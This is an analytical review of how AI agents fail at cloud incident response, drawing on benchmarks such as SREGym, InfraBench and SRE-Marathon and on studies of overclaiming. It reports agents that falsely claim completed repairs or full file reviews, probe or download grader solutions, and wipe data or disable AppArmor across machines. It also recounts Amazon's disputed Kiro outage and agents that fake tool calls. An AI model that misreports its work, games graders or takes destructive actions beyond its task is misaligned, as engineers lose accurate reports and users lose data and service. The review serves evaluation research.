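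An agent may also rely on a signal that doesn't show whether the service works. After the restart, it lists the containers, sees that user-service is running and concludes that the service has recovered. But user-service was running throughout the outage, so the same check would have passed before the repair. A cleared alert can also mislead. In SRE-Marathon, alerts for a high error rate fire only if the request rate is also above a minimum. Under a rule like this, the alert clears if enough users give up and leave, even though the port is still wrong. Agents in InfraBench's Pelican task made a related mistake when they trusted the word "approved" in a registry that still held the old key.

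Sometimes the agent checks the repair correctly, but the fault returns later. The agent sets the forwarding port to 9090 in the running system, logs in successfully and reports the repair. The next deployment then resets the port to 9999, the value still in the repository. The report was true when the agent wrote it, but an engineer would reasonably have assumed that the repair would last. In a worked example from Tian and colleagues, an agent restarts a service and the symptom disappears, then returns while the fault is still active. Watching the service for longer would catch such a relapse, but it wouldn't help much with the port if the next deployment is days away, so the agent has to check the repository too.

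Finally, an agent can report work it did not do. Suppose it corrects the port in the running service and tests one log-in, which works. It then writes that it also updated the repository and confirmed that users can post. An oracle that tests only log-ins would find nothing wrong, but an engineer who trusts the report won't correct the repository.

An investigator can find a missing check or an inflated report from the record of the agent's commands alone. They also need to know whether users could log in at the time to recognise a weak check, and they have to look at the service again later to recognise a relapse.

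### Tools that report success

An agent can also pass on a false report from one of its tools. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) catalogues 22 incidents from about eight weeks of running a personal assistant, a system with some 40 scheduled jobs, many of which use language models. In one incident, the gateway that carries the assistant's messages was down for nine hours. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was healthy. A second safeguard logged a warning that alerted nobody, and a quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts from a third. An agent that called such a script would receive "success" as a genuine tool result.

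In another incident, a weekly review job failed to get an answer from its model. Backup code filled the review with leftover headings, and a status file recorded that the model had worked because the code always wrote `"llm": true`. The result looked plausible enough that nobody noticed the failure for weeks.

In the longest incident, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking the tools used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as "normal". An agent that checks a repair by searching the logs for remaining errors could be misled in the same way if it lacks permission to read them and its tool returns an empty result instead of a permission error.

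Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The operating environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 |
| The design rested on a wrong assumption | 4 |
| Software dropped the error or removed its cause from the message | 5 |
| A model turned the error into a plausible story | 4 |
| Someone skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 |

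In one of the four incidents with plausible stories, a model received error messages in place of notes. It wrote an analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. This share is weak evidence about other systems because Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed. The catalogue also covers only one system, which is not a cloud service. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude and without independent reviewers. Several of the failures, including the one in the restart script, were in ordinary code, so a more honest model would not have prevented them.

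### What the cloud benchmarks measure

Neither SREGym nor SRE-Marathon scores agents on whether their reports are true. SREGym's results do put an upper limit on how often agents make some of these false claims, because its agents signal when they have finished a repair and a program then tests the system. Clark and colleagues found that, without noise, repairs failed despite a correct diagnosis in 11% of runs for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, 16% for Claude Code, 24% for Codex and 32% for Stratus with Kimi K2.5. The rate of false claims in these runs must be lower, since some agents ran out of time without signalling, and others may have signalled only that they had stopped trying.

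Agents do sometimes notice a failed repair and try again. This partly explains why, in runs without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 still repaired the system 62% of the time after a wrong diagnosis, and Claude Code 54% of the time.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how runs end. They used the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to label 310 ITBench runs by an agent built with Codex. MAST is a list of 14 failure patterns that researchers derived from more than 1,600 runs of seven agent frameworks. The patterns fall into three categories: system design, communication between agents or with their environment, and verification.

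Three of the patterns concern how an agent decides that it is done. An agent that is "unaware of termination conditions" doesn't recognise when to stop. In "premature termination" it gives up too soon, and in "incorrect verification" it wrongly concludes that it has succeeded. MAST counts the first as a design failure and the other two as verification failures.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS 120B |
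|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure patterns per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Action does not match the agent's reasoning | 31% | 92% (failed runs) | 94% |
| Agent loses earlier conversation | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but they give a figure only for Gemini 3 Flash, where it was more common in failed runs than in successful ones (up 52%). Gemini often found the right signals but stopped before cross-checking them. Kimi K2's failed runs stood out for premature termination (up 46%) and for not recognising when to stop (up 43%). It is unclear whether these increases are relative or in percentage points.

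They are also inconsistent about which failures are fatal, meaning that an agent rarely recovers from them. They first name incorrect verification as the most prominent fatal failure, then list it as recoverable, saying that the agent does verify, but poorly. They also move a mismatch between reasoning and action from fatal to recoverable. They treat only the failure to recognise when to stop as fatal both times. Their later list of fatal failures adds premature termination, losing the conversation, drifting off the task and failing to ask for clarification. By contrast, over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs included repeated steps, which makes sense because an engineer also rereads a metric to see whether a service is recovering.

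The analysis is more informative about diagnosis than about repair. It measures success by recall, which is apparently the share of true causes that the agent named, so an agent that "declares victory" here mostly claims to have found a fault. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring agents to show evidence, such as a cleared alert, before they may stop. That would catch some unfounded claims but not all, because on ITBench itself a restart loop can clear some alerts without fixing anything.

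### Confident endings in customer service

Rates of false completion claims are available only for other kinds of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program judges each run by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a message that claimed success, which is about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs that ended this way ranged from 13% to 79% across models and was highest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model.

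The type of work mattered even more. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result. But the telephone tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani warns that one such setting can't establish the cause.

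Advani identified the claims by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed". A manual check of 200 failed runs agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases. The method may still count some true statements as false, because an agent that processed a refund for the wrong amount fails the task but uses the same words.

Confident wording also misled other models. Advani asked five models to judge whether runs had succeeded, using several prompts. The judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. When the agent's closing message contained phrases of success, the judges were more likely to rate the task as completed, whether or not it was. A second model that reads only the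 agent's account is therefore a poor substitute for a log-in test.

### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with what the agents did, not with the final state of a system. They say an agent *overclaims* when evidence in its own context contradicts what it claims in its final response about what it did or how much it completed. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work.

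In this September 2026 study, agents were asked to review between 100 and 519 files in each of five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted into the context window of each proprietary model, so agents using those models could have read them all. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the reports of incomplete reviews into those that admitted the gap, those that did not mention it and those that explicitly claimed a complete review. They use "omission" to mean an unmentioned gap, not a skipped repair step.

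| Model | Reviews that opened every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: gap unmentioned | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
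| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Each model made 100 reviews, except Gemini, which made 40 because it refused three of the five scenarios. Overall, 68% of the reviews were incomplete, and 80% of those were misleading, meaning they either claimed to be full reviews or didn't mention the gap. The judge assessed each incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them, though it could still have been consistently wrong.

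In one security audit, GPT-5.6 Terra never opened 25 of the 100 files. Its report listed what the review covered, including every registered route through which other programs call the service, but didn't mention the unopened files. The researchers had planted one defect in each of four files. The agent read all four in full but found only two of the defects, so the unopened files don't explain the two it missed. In another review, the same model wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. Other claims were false. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

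Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (77%), but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

The researchers also ran 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited agents from using subagents, helpers that can do part of an agent's work. With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from about 46% to 31% of all reviews.

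The rates from these tasks don't carry over to incident response. Reading hundreds of files is tedious, and nothing happens if an agent skips one, whereas log-ins keep failing while a service has the wrong port. Smyth and colleagues also made the scenarios demanding on purpose, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The closest parallel in a repair is the routine work at the end, such as checking each dependent service or configuration file, where skipping an item causes no immediate error.

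### Why would a model learn to do this?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish. If a grader sees only the final report, a report that mentions a gap may score lower than one that describes the work as complete, and the model would learn to write reports that satisfy the grader. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then have included no cases where a model claimed to have finished but had not, and such cases would appear only on longer or duller tasks.

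The study didn't test either explanation. The first has some support, since OpenAI attributed false claims by its older model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so this training evidently did not carry over well to file reviews.

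### Agents that looked for the grader

Some agents in InfraBench tried to find or use the grader, the program that scores them. Gao and colleagues searched the 16,511 recorded commands for dangerous actions and flagged 27, of which 22 were such attempts. Eight of the 18 agent-model pairs made these attempts, and 19 of the 22 occurred in a single task, which asks the agent to recover a damaged database.

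Most of these commands listed the grader's directories or collected its tests. One agent ran the grading script and read the files that held its score, and another twice downloaded a published solution. The database task is adapted from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, which may be why a solution was available.

Listing a directory can be ordinary exploration, and an engineer who found a test script might well run it to check a repair. Downloading the solution is much harder to defend. Gao and colleagues disclosed the behaviour but kept the affected scores, so some of the successes on this task may not reflect the agent's own work. Grader probing was rare among the recorded commands, but the logs have gaps, so its true frequency is unknown.

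A company's cloud service has alerts, health checks and incident records instead of a benchmark grader. An agent that has learned to look for whatever determines its score might focus on these signals and report success because an alert has cleared.

### Mistake or deception?

A false claim is deceptive if the agent has information that contradicts it and makes the claim to give the reader a false belief. A trace can often establish that the claim is false and that the agent received contrary information. It is much weaker evidence of purpose. Three versions of the port example show the difference:

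- The agent restarts user-service, never tries to log in and reports that log-ins work. The trace shows that the claim is unfounded, but the agent may simply have assumed that the restart worked.
- The agent tries to log in, fails and reports that it verified log-ins. Its own context contradicts the report. This is an overclaim by Smyth and colleagues' definition, but the agent may have confused this test with another one, or the software around it may have removed the result from a long context.
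- The agent fails to log in, writes in its reasoning that the report should hide this, and replaces the failed result with an invented success. This would justify calling the claim deceptive.

An agent's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers, so an agent may have planned to deceive even if no such plan appears in its reasoning.

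Some false claims look like mistakes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly and then certified the proof. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. Similarly, an agent that has seen many successful restarts could report the usual outcome instead of the actual one.

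Other cases are harder to explain as mistakes. Smyth and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigation covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

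An experiment could look for deception by varying whether the agent expects someone to test log-ins after it finishes a repair. If the agent made fewer false claims when it expected a test, that wouldn't be enough to prove deception, because it might also have worked more carefully. Researchers would have to compare runs in which the agent did the same work and saw the same results. If the reports still differed, expecting a test would have changed what the agent was willing to claim.

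## When does an agent's repair do harm?

In the port example, restarting user-service does not help users log in, but it does little damage. Deleting and reinstalling the whole application also fails to help them, and it erases their accounts. An oracle that tests only logins would give both repairs the same score.

### Four ways a repair can go wrong

The restart is an ineffective repair that mainly wastes time. An agent can also repair the wrong thing, for instance by raising the search service's memory limit because one of its containers crashed. Or it can make the right repair with a damaging side effect, for instance if it corrects the port by replacing the entire network configuration and cuts off another service. An agent can also do damage before it repairs anything. If it deletes a misbehaving container to see whether a new one works better, Kubernetes normally discards the old container's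 logs too, which may have been the only evidence of the cause.

An ineffective repair matters most when time is short. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues compared two runs with the same kind of fault, a bad image tag. (The tag tells Kubernetes which version of a program to run.) The remedy was to roll back to the previous version. Keep-agent did this three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered within another five minutes. The other run is the one in which Claude Code found the right service but reached the rollback only after other remedies had failed, too late for it to work. (The model was Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, since the benchmark ran no Claude models.)

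### Wiping a machine to make it rejoin

Four InfraBench tasks use Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of each record on several machines, called nodes. In one task the agent has to reconcile copies that disagree, and in another a network fault has split the nodes. Gao and colleagues found that some agents deleted live copies of the data or wiped a node to force it to rejoin the others.

Wiping a node is tempting because an empty node can usually fetch its data from the rest of the cluster. This works as long as the other nodes hold complete, correct copies. If the wiped node had the only good copy of a record, that record is lost.

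Three of the commands that Gao and colleagues flagged as dangerous were destructive file operations, one by Grok 4.5 and two by Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both models still got full marks on every attempt at the two tasks where they ran these commands. Either the data survived elsewhere or the final checks did not cover what was missing. Either way, the agents risked losing data they had not been told to delete.

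Two other flagged commands disabled AppArmor, a Linux security module that uses a separate profile for each program to limit what it may do. When one profile interfered with installing the Ceph storage system on seven machines, Claude Opus 4.8 and Cursor's Composer 2.5 each disabled AppArmor broadly across the machines, while other agents dealt with only that profile. The installation required administrator rights, so the objection is to how much protection the two agents removed.

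Opus 4.8 was also the only model to pass every check of the Ceph installation in all three attempts. InfraBench therefore gave full marks to an attempt in which the model had turned off protection on seven machines. A company that chose its agent by this score would not learn that the protection had been turned off.

Gao and colleagues flagged only these five commands and the attempts to find or use the grader. But their search evidently missed most cases of a more common kind of damage.

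### Opening a damaged database

The database task in InfraBench shows that inspecting a system can be risky, although engineers tend to think that only changes are. The task uses SQLite, a small database that stores its data in ordinary files. SQLite can write recent changes to a separate file, the write-ahead log, and copy them into the main file later. This copying, called a checkpoint, can happen automatically when a program opens the database and closes it again.

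Normally a checkpoint loses nothing. But if the log is damaged, SQLite may skip the parts it can't read and then delete the log. In the InfraBench task, the log contains data the agent needs for the recovery, so an agent that opens the database to see what is wrong can destroy that data. The agent can avoid this by copying all the database files first and opening only the copy.

Of the 18 agent-model pairs, 13 opened the database before saving the log in at least one attempt. Five pairs got full marks for this task in all three attempts, and four scored zero in all three. The five with full marks may well be the five that never opened the database too early, although Gao and colleagues don't list which pairs did. The full marks are weaker evidence than usual, because most of the attempts to find or use the grader occurred in this task.

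The mistake is easy to make because opening a database looks like a read-only operation. An approval rule that lets an agent run read-only commands freely would probably allow it. Investigating for longer would help an agent that stops at the first anomaly, but it can also do harm if the agent hasn't saved the evidence first.

### Repairs that work after a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis doesn't always lead to a failed repair. In SREGym without noise, Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of the faults correctly. It repaired the system in 83.6% of the runs with a correct diagnosis and in 54.1% of the others. Its overall repair rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by how often each case occurred:

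0.726 × 0.836 + 0.274 × 0.541 ≈ 0.607 + 0.148 = 0.755

The second term, 0.148, is the share of all runs in which the agent repaired the system after a wrong diagnosis. Dividing it by 0.755 gives 0.196, so about a fifth of the successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. The percentages that Clark and colleagues report, each based on 270 runs, give the counts for the other agents:

| Agent and model | Successful repairs, no noise | Of these, after a wrong diagnosis | Successful repairs, noise | Of these, after a wrong diagnosis |
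|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 204 | 40 (20%) | 206 | 61 (30%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 172 | 28 (16%) | 167 | 43 (26%) |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 212 | 64 (30%) | 165 | 58 (35%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 109 | 35 (32%) | 113 | 41 (36%) |

With noise, Claude Code made 27 fewer correct diagnoses but no fewer successful repairs. It more often fixed a system whose fault it had misidentified, which the repair rate alone does not show.

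Wrong diagnoses vary widely in how wrong they are. A diagnosis that fails SREGym's checklist can still identify the right component and so lead the agent to the right place.

According to Clark and colleagues, one reason for these successes is that agents often recognised a symptom and applied the usual fix without understanding the cause. In the port example, an agent that knows only that log-ins broke at 02:11 could undo the latest configuration change and restore the service without noticing the port. Engineers do this too, and it is often sensible to restore service first. The repair can do harm later if the agent wrongly names a crash as the cause in its report and the team spends its time preventing crashes.

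The other reason is that the agent saw the failure persist, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. This is why Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made about twice as many attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one. Trying again is better than giving up, but each extra attempt changes a running system based on a theory that may be wrong. Some attempts have no real target, as in one run where the agent proposed repairs to a network rule that did not exist.

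Stratus can undo a failed attempt before it makes the next one, which limits the damage. An agent without this ability may leave the changes from every failed attempt in place. SREGym might not detect these changes, because its oracle checks only the final state. A memory limit that the agent raised for no reason would probably pass. The score also does not include what users experienced between the first attempt and the last.

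Repair rates were 25 to 46 percentage points lower after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one. A correct diagnosis surely helps, but some of this gap probably exists because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

### Are users better off with the agent?

SRE-Marathon is one of the few benchmarks that measure harm during a run. Tian and colleagues count an action as out of scope if it touches a service that the fault could not have affected. The simple ReAct agent's actions were out of scope 22% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and 35% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions with either model. These shares are unstable because the agents acted so rarely. On one application, the ReAct agent's share was 14%, 25% or 59%, depending on the schedule of faults.

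An action can also be in scope but pointless. With Kimi K2.5, only 1.4% of Keep-agent's actions were out of scope, but 46% of all its actions did not touch a service that was faulty at the time. Some of these probably came after the benchmark had removed the fault, and others may have targeted a neighbouring service that only showed symptoms.

To measure the effect on users, Tian and colleagues estimate how many requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. Let *e* be the share of requests that fail at a given moment, *l* the share that are too slow and *q* the number of requests per second. The total over the run is

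D = ∫ min(1, *e* + *l*) × *q* dt

The degradation level is the value of D in a run with the agent, divided by its value in a run with the same faults and no agent. If 240 requests go badly without the agent and 120 go badly with it, the level is 50%. If 300 go badly with the agent, the level is 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

Levels ranged from 77.4% to 150.5%. The table lists some of them with the number of actions each method carried out in its three runs with Kimi K2.5. RAG makes one model call per turn, using telemetry retrieved beforehand. OpenSRE is an open-source operations agent, and OpsMem is a diagnosis method that the researchers equipped with repair tools.

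| Method | Actions with Kimi K2.5 | Degradation level, Kimi K2.5 | Degradation level, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook (no model) | 179 | 111.0% | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent | 69 | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| RAG | 68 | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| ReAct | 46 | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| OpenSRE | 30 | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| OpsMem | 5 | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| ORBIT | 0 | 92.8% | 98.6% |

(Runbook uses no model, so its single result appears in both columns.)

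Degradation with RAG was 150.5% of the no-agent level, but chance may account for some or all of the increase. In the bottom rows, ORBIT changed nothing, yet measured degradation was 7% lower than without an agent. OpsMem carried out five actions in three runs, and degradation was 24% higher. One of those five could have been very harmful, but chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the researchers compared each run with only one no-agent recording. Keep-agent acted about as often as RAG, and a similar share of its actions missed every active fault, yet degradation was 92.1% of the no-agent level.

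The results show that an agent's actions don't necessarily benefit users. Finding out which of these methods does the most harm would take many repeated runs with and without each agent.

### Undoing correct work

An agent can also do harm by undoing a successful repair that someone wrongly blames for a different problem. Suppose the agent has set the port back to 9090 and log-ins work. An hour later, users at one partner company can't log in because of a fault in that company's own network. A manager writes, "Your port change broke this. Please sort it out." If the agent restores port 9999, it brings back the original outage for everyone.

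Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how often models give in to false accusations. They ran 14 models in Claude Code on 365 tasks from six domains. In each task, the work is correct when the accusation arrives. The agent can find the reasons for the work in its files, but it can't reach the system that holds the facts that would disprove the accusation. It should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Afterwards, a program replays a fixed set of events, such as user connections, and counts how many now fail.

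In one task, a setting tells a web server which certificate to use for encrypted connections to example.com. An infrastructure lead blames this setting for a certificate mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting after acknowledging that it had no replacement certificate and that the removal would disable encrypted connections. In the replay, all 60 test connections succeed with the approved certificate and all 60 fail without it. Three other models kept the setting and asked for the certificate provider to check.

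Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of its runs, the lowest share of any model. The share was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The models also went wrong in different ways. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, accepted the blame in 95% of the runs in which it did damage. In more than half of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 did damage (11.5% of all its runs), it cited the evidence for the existing work and then damaged the work anyway. The agents that saw signs of a wrong password and still blamed memory made a similar mistake during diagnosis.

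The source of the accusation affected how often agents acted on it. When it was in the project's background files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. This is a concern in incident response, where agents routinely read runbooks, old tickets and notes that nobody has checked recently. The rate of damage also varied with the program the model ran in. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a rival program.

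Because every accusation in the benchmark is false, a model that never changed anything in response would get a perfect score. In a real incident, a colleague who says the last change broke something is often right. We therefore can't tell from the study whether Sonnet 5 is better at judging accusations or merely more reluctant to act on them. Mao and colleagues say their design could be extended to justified accusations, which would help separate these explanations.

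### Two disputes about Amazon's outages

There is little public evidence about harm in production, and most of it concerns Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in mid-December 2025, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. It is unclear whether Kiro was repairing something, because the summary describes the work only as "certain changes".

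Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee had broader permissions than expected.

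These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Amazon's published reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Excessive permissions explain why the agent was able to delete it, but not why it did. Amazon argues correctly that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, but it has published nothing that shows whether an engineer with those permissions would have deleted a working environment. Amazon did add mandatory peer review for production access as a safeguard.

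The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". Outsiders can't tell which account is right because neither side has published records.

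A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages of Amazon's online shop. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a lot at once, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Fortune (2026) adds that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting the briefing was prepared for. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

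Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, but it would be more accurate to call the tool's bad advice one of several causes.

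If Amazon's account is right, the tool based its advice on a real but outdated document, and a person carried out that advice. So a rule that only people may make changes would not have prevented this incident.

The size of the incident with the wiki is unknown. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported figures of about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders for an outage on 2 March, but it is unclear whether that was the same incident. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocks Amazon's two rebuttals as a shift from "informing" to "coping". The complaint about tone is fair, but it adds no evidence about the causes.

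### When engineers arrive after the agent

Automation could cause outages long before language models existed. AWS blamed its large outage of October 2025 on a bug in automation software. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will make such incidents harder to handle.

Hochstein is responding to Boris Tane, who has founded a company to put agents on call. Tane wants agents to respond to every alert first and to page a person only when they meet something new, with the evidence already assembled. Hochstein agrees that agents will often succeed, but worries about the rare incident that is too complex for them. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising its limits and calling for help. Hochstein expects it may instead try a repair, make things worse and try again. People would then join late and face a harder problem than the original one.

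They would also have to understand both the broken system and what the agent has been doing to it. Hochstein points out that engineers can usually predict how a colleague will behave, whereas agents pursue goals in ways people don't expect. The main example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hochstein thinks more capable models may be even harder to predict.

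This is a forecast, and Hochstein cites no outage that went this way, but the experiments support parts of it. Agents often settle on a wrong explanation and sometimes report success when they have failed, in which case they may not page an engineer. However, an agent's commands are usually on record, while those of a tired engineer working at night may not be. A fair comparison would also count the many short outages that a fast first response spares users.

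The record helps only if someone has time to read it. In the port example, an engineer who joins after four failed repairs might find that log-ins still fail and that the agent has restarted the database, raised the memory limit on search and rewritten a network rule. Some of the symptoms would come from the port and some from the repairs. If nobody has stopped the agent, it may be working on a fifth repair while the engineer tries to undo the first.

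## How do the failures differ between kinds of faults?

The wrong port in user-service is fairly easy to trace because it breaks one service, every failed request ends there, and the wrong number is in a setting that an agent can read. Other faults leave weaker clues. A bad disk can look like a badly written application, and an overloaded system can stay down long after the cause of the overload is gone.

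Some faults are also much more common than others. Tian and colleagues based the mix of faults in SRE-Marathon on a study of severe incidents at one cloud provider in 2020–21. Code bugs caused 27.0% of those incidents and configuration bugs 12.5%, and failed dependencies, infrastructure and deployments caused most of the rest. Benchmarks often have a different mix, probably because a wrong setting is easier to create than a realistic code bug. Only 98 of the 754 cases in *Cloud-OpsBench*, or 13%, are code defects. An agent's overall score on such a benchmark can therefore differ considerably from its success rate in production.

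### Familiar and unfamiliar failures in SREGym

Clark and colleagues divide SREGym's 90 problems into three groups. They took 34 from older benchmarks and wrote 43 with similar failures in other applications and components. The remaining 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as disk errors and overload that sustains itself. The table shows results without noise, with end-to-end success in the first three columns.

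| Agent and model | End-to-end, older problems | End-to-end, similar problems | End-to-end, new kinds | Correct diagnosis, new kinds | Working repair, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% | 33.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 41.0% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 15.4% | 12.8% |

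The agents did about as well on the similar problems as on the older ones. This suggests that they hadn't simply memorised the older benchmarks, which are public. It also suggests that an unfamiliar application is less of an obstacle than an unfamiliar kind of failure.

Claude Code's drop comes entirely from diagnosis. It repaired 74.4% of the new kinds of failure, slightly more than the 71.6% it repaired among the older problems. But the percentages imply that 18 of its 29 successful repairs in the new group followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 11 of 73 in the older group. Codex and Stratus became worse at both diagnosis and repair.

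Thirteen problems are a small sample, and three runs of the same problem tell us less than runs of three different problems would. In the worst case, an agent either always or never solves a given problem, so that 39 runs are worth no more than 13. The standard error of Claude Code's 28.2%, which measures how far such a figure typically strays by chance, would then be

√(0.282 × 0.718 / 13) ≈ 0.125

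or 12.5 percentage points. Even so, the drop from the older problems to the new ones would be about twice its own standard error for Claude Code and more than three times for Codex and for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. So the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Smaller differences within the new group mean little. Claude Code's lead over Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 is only four runs. With noise, Claude Code's end-to-end successes on these problems rose from 11 runs to 19 (48.7%), but this increase, like the one in its correct diagnoses, is probably due to chance.

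Clark and colleagues publish results for each problem but no averages for hardware faults, metastable failures, concurrent faults or correlated faults. In these categories, the individual cases are more informative than the rates.

### Bugs in the code

A bug can leave every container healthy and every setting correct. In one example from SRE-Marathon, a new check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects valid prices below one dollar. The change passes the service's tests. The evidence is a new error message, a recent deployment and the code itself. Tian and colleagues include 224 such bugs in their catalogue of 700 faults, but they don't report success rates by category.

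*Cloud-OpsBench* comes closer to comparing kinds of faults. Its researchers created each fault on a real Kubernetes cluster, confirmed that it had the intended effect, and saved the output of 12 diagnostic tools for agents to query. The benchmark covers 57 types of fault in two applications, Online Boutique (11 services) and TrainTicket (41 services). Eleven models each worked in a ReAct loop of up to 20 steps, and a diagnosis counted as correct only if it identified both the faulty component and the type of fault.

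The researchers assigned a difficulty to each category of fault before running any agent:

- **Easy:** containers that Kubernetes can't place or start, and failures while running, such as a wrong health check or database password.
- **Medium:** exceeded quotas, wrong routing between services, and Kubernetes components that have stopped.
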